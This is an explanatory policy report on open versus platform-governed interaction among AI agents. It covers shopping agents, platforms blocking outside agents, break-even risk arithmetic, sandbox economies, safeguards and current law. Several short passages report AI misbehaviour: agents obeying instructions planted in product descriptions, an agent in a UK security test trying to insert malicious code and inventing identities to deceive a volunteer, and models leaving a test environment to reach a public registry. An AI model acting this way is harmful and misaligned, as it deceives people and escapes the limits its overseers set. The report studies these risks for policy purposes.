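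AI shopping agents are also unreliable. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 personal agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba also reports that only 23% of adults trust AI to make purchases for them.

Most of these purchases probably did not involve two agents, since Forter found that only 20% of agent orders went through a protocol designed for agent commerce. The best sales figures come from closed systems. Wahba cites an estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in extra sales in 2025, and reports that customers who used Walmart's spent 35% more per order than average. Both figures measure retailers' gains. Customers who spend more may have found better products or may have followed the shop's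 suggestions too readily.

### Why not leave it to the big platforms?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between an agent that users bring with them and one that a platform lends them, which they call a "bowling-shoe" agent. A platform's own agent has better access to the platform's data and is easier to use. But it may favour products that earn the platform more, and the platform has no reason to have it mention a cheaper shop elsewhere. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* warns that shoppers cannot see whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products.

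Platforms have begun to block outside agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). eBay started blocking some agents in November. One user's agent had compiled a daily list of watches for sale on eBay for several weeks before it lost access (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*).

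A US appeals court has limited one way of excluding agents. In March, Amazon won an order blocking Perplexity's browser assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. The court overturned the order on 4 August because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also said the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost (2026), *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

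The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still set its own terms of service. The court expressly declined to create a new legal regime for agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Competition is the most obvious reason to let outside agents in, since an agent that can visit every shop can find the best offer. But prices may not fall. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, and it largely did not. They add that firms may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Amazon's stated security concerns are also reasonable, because some agents readily obey instructions in product descriptions.

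**Freedom to switch** matters because an agent gradually learns its user's habits. When Anthropic's models became much more expensive for OpenClaw users, those users could keep their agents' memory files and try another company's model. Governed platforms could offer similar freedom by letting users export their data in a common format. A user's agent may also perform worse on a platform that reserves its best tools for its own agents.

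**Small developers and sellers** benefit if they can enter without permission. Without a common standard, connecting 50 kinds of agent to 200 services could take 10,000 connectors. With a standard such as MCP, it takes about 250, one for each agent and each service, so a single developer can reach every agent. OpenClaw began as one person's weekend project. But open entry also let in malicious skills and false reviewers, and small users may be at a disadvantage after they join. In Project Deal, sellers whose agents ran on the stronger model received $24.18 on average when the buyer's agent ran on the weaker one, compared with $18.63 when both used the stronger model. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

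**Spreading power among more firms** is harder than removing one gatekeeper. On public blockchains, anyone can see trades waiting to be processed, and whoever decides their order can profit at the traders' expense. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws the general lesson that "whoever controls the queue captures the rent." For agents, the queue might be a registry's search results. Most agents also depend on models from a few companies, no matter how many platforms they can visit.

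Public failures are easier to study than private ones. Because the records were public, outside researchers could analyse Moltbook, flag suspicious reviewers in agent registries and find the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. By contrast, no outsider could read the message board inside OpenAI's systems until OpenAI invited investigators in.

The researchers benefited from public records, not from the absence of rules. A governed marketplace could publish its records or share them with researchers, while two personal assistants that email each other in an open environment leave nothing for outsiders to read. But public records can expose users' private information.

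### Which benefits need an ungoverned setting?

"Open" can mean that any agent may enter or that nobody is in charge. Most of the benefits need only open entry, and some of the most ambitious ones also need an operator. For example, Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could rank thousands of jobs or candidates for their users, which people find exhausting to do themselves. This would make it practical to use deferred acceptance, a matching method that leaves no worker and employer who would both rather have each other than the match they received. Someone would still have to collect the rankings and run the method.

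The grades below use the same scale as the risks.

| Benefit | Evidence grade | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agents search and buy for their users | Observed among AI agents in use | Shops that admit agents |
| Developers share tools with many kinds of agent | Observed among AI agents in use | A common standard |
| Outsiders discover and study failures | Observed among AI agents in use | Public records |
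| Lower transaction costs lead to extra trades | Observed in a comparable older system | A way to find and trust strangers |
| Agents bargain with one another for their users | Shown only in experiments | A marketplace with agents on both sides |
| Outside agents make shops compete harder | Argued only | Access to rival platforms |
| Users can change agents without starting again | Argued only | Portable data |
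| Agents' rankings improve matching | Argued only | A central operator |

The fourth grade is based on older systems such as Airbnb and Upwork, which made it practical for strangers to trade. Both have operators that set rules.

The best argument for leaving some interaction outside any platform's control is that operators can abuse their authority. Amazon, for example, runs its own shopping assistant and also decides which rival assistants may use its store. Requiring platforms to admit outside agents on fair terms would address this and still let them remove fraudsters. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to mandate such interoperability, but warn that the largest firms could influence the rules to protect themselves. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly predicts that the same technology will bring broad gains under some institutions and concentrated profits under others. If the firms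 that write the rules also compete under them, their rivals can at least get started in an environment without an operator.

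## How the risks can be weighed against the benefits

An environment without an operator helps newcomers get started but leaves nobody to stop a spreading failure. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely such a failure is and how much damage it would do. Nobody has measured either, but simple arithmetic shows how large the risk would have to be to outweigh the benefits.

### The break-even probability

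Suppose open interaction brings people a benefit of B a year, and a systemic failure would cost them L. The two balance when:

break-even yearly probability = B ÷ L

The amounts in this and the following calculations are invented for illustration. If B is $50 million and L is $2 billion, the break-even probability is 2.5%. Open interaction is worth it if such a failure happens less than once in 40 years on average.

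B should include only the benefits that people would lose by choosing the next-best arrangement. If a marketplace with an operator could provide $40 million of the benefit and prevent the failure, the open environment adds only $10 million, and the break-even probability drops to 0.5%. This correction could be large, because most of the benefits depend only on open entry.

### When others bear the loss

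A platform's operator decides whether to keep it open, but compares only its own gains and losses. Suppose the operator earns $10 million of the $50 million and owns assets worth $40 million. A failure would bankrupt the operator, and other people would bear the remaining $1.96 billion of losses, which economists call an externality.

operator's break-even probability = $10 million ÷ $40 million = 25%

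If the true risk is 10% a year, the operator can expect to gain $6 million a year, while society as a whole can expect to lose $150 million. An operator that is careful and estimates the risk correctly could therefore still keep the platform open.

The owner of a single agent has even less reason for caution, because an hour spent setting up a sandbox mainly protects strangers whose agents might otherwise receive a harmful instruction from the owner's agent.

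### Rare but enormous losses

A single figure for L hides how much failures can vary. If most are small but a few are enormous, the losses have a heavy tail. A common formula for such losses is:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^a

A lower exponent a means a heavier tail. In the table, the assumed smallest loss is $100 million and the assumed yearly benefit is $50 million.

| Exponent a | Median loss | Average loss | Break-even probability |
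|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $126 million | $150 million | 33% |
| 1.5 | $159 million | $300 million | 17% |
| 1.1 | $188 million | $1.1 billion | 4.5% |

The median failure costs only about 50% more in the last row than in the first, but the average failure costs seven times as much. A record of modest incidents can therefore lead people to underestimate the average cost. The chance that the first ten failures all cost less than the average is 48% with an exponent of 1.1, compared with 3% with an exponent of 3.

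Losses from AI agents could plausibly be heavy-tailed, because an outbreak can die out after a few infections or grow until it runs out of targets, and the failure of a shared model can stop all its users at once. Nobody has enough records of losses to estimate the tail exponent.

### Harm that lasts

A repairable failure costs much less than a permanent one. If a failure costs $200 million a year and takes two years to repair, the total is $400 million and the break-even probability is 12.5%. If the same harm is permanent, the loss equals the sum that would earn $200 million a year in interest forever. At 4% interest, that is $5 billion, which lowers the break-even probability to 1%. At 2% interest, it is $10 billion, and the break-even probability is 0.5%.

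Some harms from agents, such as leaked medical records, are clearly permanent. Whether others are permanent depends on timing. Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems, monitoring and ways to halt agents are cheaper to build while open environments are forming, and may be impossible to add once large populations of agents depend on other arrangements. Restrictions can also be hard to undo, especially if the largest platforms use the resulting delay to secure their position.

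### What waiting can teach

Waiting gives up some benefits, but it can prevent a mistake. Suppose a platform would run for ten years and provide $50 million a year in benefits, but a failure would cost $2 billion. The yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%. On average, the platform would produce a net gain of $40 million a year at the lower rate and a net loss of $30 million a year at the higher one.

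| Choice | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Open now, with no way to close later | $50 million |
| Open now, learn the risk within a year, and close if it is 4% | $185 million |
| Wait a year, learn the risk, and open only if it is 0.5% | $180 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and open anyway | $45 million |

Waiting is far better than opening a platform that nobody can close, provided the wait reveals the risk. If the operator can close the platform, opening it at once is slightly better than waiting.

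Watching for disasters reveals very little about how safe the platform is. One year without a disaster raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50% to only 51%, and ten such years raise it to only 59%. Most of the useful information has to come from tests, near misses and smaller incidents.

### Which numbers are known

The benefit, B, can be partly measured. Payment companies know how much agents spend, but spending doesn't measure the benefit. If a shopper would have bought the same television without an agent, the gain is a better price or a few saved minutes. The operator's share of a loss can also be partly worked out from its contracts and accounts.

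The probability of a systemic failure, the size of the resulting loss and the likelihood of extreme losses are all guesses, because no failure among AI agents has yet caused a loss on a systemic scale and failure rates from staged experiments cannot substitute for that data. The choice of discount rate is partly an ethical judgment about how much harm to future people should count.

Even moderate uncertainty about B and L produces a very wide range of break-even probabilities. If B is between $10 million and $100 million and L is between $500 million and $20 billion, the break-even probability ranges from 0.05% to 20%. The calculation cannot settle whether to allow open interaction, but it helps explain why reasonable people disagree.

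### Permit and correct, or restrict first?

Some policymakers would let agents interact and would fix problems as they appear. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, says regulation should enable innovation. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

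Their best argument is that early rules often fit the technology badly. The EU wrote its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act suits agents poorly. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no correct answer to compare its decision with. Many early problems could also be fixed, as when Moltbook reset its exposed keys.

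This approach is weakest against rare disasters, since a few years without one are little evidence of safety. It also needs someone with the power to make corrections. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF has suggested releasing agents' capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time. Meta could do that with Muse, but nobody can phase in software that people already run on their own machines.

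Others would restrict agents until developers can show they are safe. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers lean this way, though they do not call for a ban. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that in November they called for the pace of development and deployment to be set according to the danger. They also want stronger testing and safeguards for deployments that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

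The case for restriction is strongest when harm is permanent and falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Delay would sacrifice some benefits, but it could prevent losses that can't be reversed. However, nobody may ever be able to show that open interaction is safe. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves an agent has an ability, but proving that it lacks one would require exhaustive tests of an agent that may be hiding it. A restriction would also affect law-abiding companies much more than agents on private computers.

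### Sandbox economies

A third option is to let agents interact within limits. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. This is broader than the sandbox that isolates one agent's tools. Sandbox economies differ in whether someone designed them deliberately and in how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the outside economy and vice versa. The table classifies some examples in these two ways.

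| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed deliberately | Magentic Marketplace, with simulated customers and businesses | Project Deal, where agents sold real goods |
| Emerged without a plan | Agents that trade in a token few people can spend | Agents that deal with people and companies across the open web |

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to take part in the human economy unless people change course, and a crash among the agents could then spread to everyone else. Sealing the agents off completely would be useless because nobody outside would benefit from their work. The practical aim is to put a border that people can control between the agents and the human economy.

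One way to build such a border is to give agents their own currency. If they can exchange at most $1 million of it in total for ordinary money each day, they can withdraw no more than $3 million during a three-day panic, however far prices fall inside the border. The protection fails if companies outside have borrowed against the agents' currency, because their lenders would lose money too.

An agent currency could also make coordination easier. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment, then spends the money on something its user cares about more.

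No single company can control how permeable the wider agent economy is. Any company that offers easier access to ordinary money may attract agents from stricter markets and weaken the border for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and a major obstacle to designing a sealed economy.

Technical borders can also fail. Techdirt quotes a report of a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a real volunteer to approve the code.

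Simulated economies avoid this danger if they have no connection to real systems. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes using them to test policies and market designs before real deployment. The reliability of the results depends on how closely the simulated agents match those in use, which keep changing.

### Limit the agent or join shared standards

An organisation can set its own limits without waiting for a sandbox economy. Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for organisations that decide to enter open environments.

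An organisation can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, which suits tasks such as answering customers' questions or extracting data from insurance claims. If a shop's agent can refund at most $50 an order on at most 200 orders a day, the agent cannot refund more than $10,000 a day, whatever a stranger's agent tells it. The shop can therefore set its maximum loss from refunds instead of guessing it. But if 1,000 shops with these limits use the same flawed agent, their combined loss could still reach $10 million a day.

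Alternatively, the organisation can keep a general-purpose agent and rely on voluntary standards. Its agent then has to find others that follow the same standards and verify that they do. This option preserves more of the benefits, but the narrow agent seems the better choice whenever a mistake would be expensive or permanent, until the supporting services mature.

### Measures short of a ban

Several intermediate measures could reduce the risk without closing an environment to strangers. The last column uses the same evidence grades as the failures.

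| Measure | Failure it reduces | Cost to openness | Who could impose it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool signing | Attackers alter a trusted tool | Developers must manage signing keys, and anonymous ones may lose users | Registries and agent frameworks | Argued only for agents, though ordinary software has long used signatures |
| Identity tied to a principal | Fake ratings, false votes and untraceable harm | Less privacy, and barriers for people without documents | Marketplaces, payment companies or legislators | Argued only; suspect reviewers are common in registries without it |
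| Rate and spending limits | Runaway purchases, overload and price spirals | Delays for honest heavy users | Owners, platforms and payment companies | Observed: a limit on Moltbook cut new agents' first-day actions from 33 to 4 |
| Cross-platform halts | Contagion and crashes that spread between platforms | Interruptions for innocent agents, and possible abuse by rivals | No one at present | Observed in a comparable older system, but only on single exchanges or within one country's markets |
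| Liability and insurance | Operators ignore losses that fall on others | Small developers may not be able to afford cover | Legislators, courts and insurers | Shown only in experiments: expected damages lowered prices set by colluding agents |
| Incident sharing | Organisations repeat one another's failures | Possible exposure of confidential records | Marketplaces by contract, governments by law | Observed once: Anthropic found another break-in while preparing records for METR |

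Tool signing proves who published a tool and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed tool can still be unsafe because an attacker can sign malware. Reid and colleagues therefore combine signing with registries that vet tools, withdraw bad ones and quickly notify the agents that use them.

Limits are the easiest measure to adopt because an owner can set them without anyone else's agreement. If they reduced the possible loss from $2 billion to $500 million but cost users $5 million a year in delayed or missed deals, the break-even probability would rise from 2.5% to 9%. Reid and colleagues caution that deciding where to set the limits is hard. For shared markets, they also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which would give people and other agents time to react.

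Liability can correct the operator's incentives. The operator in the earlier example receives a fifth of the benefit, so its break-even probability matches everyone else's if it also bears a fifth of the loss, or $400 million. It has only $40 million in assets, so it could not pay this without insurance. If the risk is 1%, insurance would cost at least $4 million a year, which still leaves a profit. At a risk of 3%, it would cost at least $12 million, and the operator would do better to close.

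Insurance works best when customers' losses come at different times. If a shared model fails, many customers could make claims at once, and the insurer might go bankrupt. The insurer would also have to set a price without knowing how likely such a failure is. Insurers might therefore refuse to cover systemic failures, or cover only a small part of the loss.

### What the law covers now

The EU's AI Act covers agents without defining them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act treats the model and the agent built on it separately. The model's developer and the agent's supplier may be different companies with different duties.

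An agent's duties depend largely on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk and faces strict requirements, while one that answers customers' questions usually only has to disclose that it is an AI. This disclosure duty protects people, so it does not require an agent to tell other agents whom it works for.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines from May 2026 treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the supplier clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer alone may not be enough. The high-risk requirements will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

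The EU's closest equivalent to rules on interaction between agents is a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful models. It covers the risk that a model may collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them. But a model's developer cannot see most of the agents that its customers' agents will interact with.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to advanced models and restrict or recall them. Its evaluation unit had just 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

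Experts disagree about whether these powers cover models that are still in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori replies that the Act is a product law, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

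The UK is relying on existing law. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published in October by the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, sets out how that law applies to personal agents. In November, the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that launch such agents. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore adds that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services on people's behalf.

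US law is less settled. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether it covers agents that act outside their instructions, and that Congress is drafting bills. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Cybersecurity agencies in the US and allied countries have jointly advised organisations to give agents only the access they need, introduce them in phases and require human approval for high-risk actions (Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*).

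### Where no one has authority

These laws give authorities power over companies, products and particular harms, but a failure may come from how different companies' agents interact. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the AI Act offers no clear way to assign liability for behaviour that emerges from a combination of agents. A court can order one company to change its agent, but no one can order changes across the whole ecosystem.

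Some harms have no obvious culprit. Suppose 10,000 AI assistants each check a clinic's booking page once a minute for a cancelled appointment. The page receives about 167 requests a second and goes down. Each owner made a reasonable request, and removing any one assistant would not have prevented the outage. Reid and colleagues identify this as a gap in the law, because the clinic has no decisive contributor to sue.

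An agent may also have no principal to hold responsible. Its owner might have set it up to act for itself, or it might keep running after its owner has died or lost track of it. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawmakers and legal scholars to decide whether such an agent should have legal personhood, which would make it a legal party in its own right. Personhood would let a victim sue the agent but would not provide money to pay the damages.
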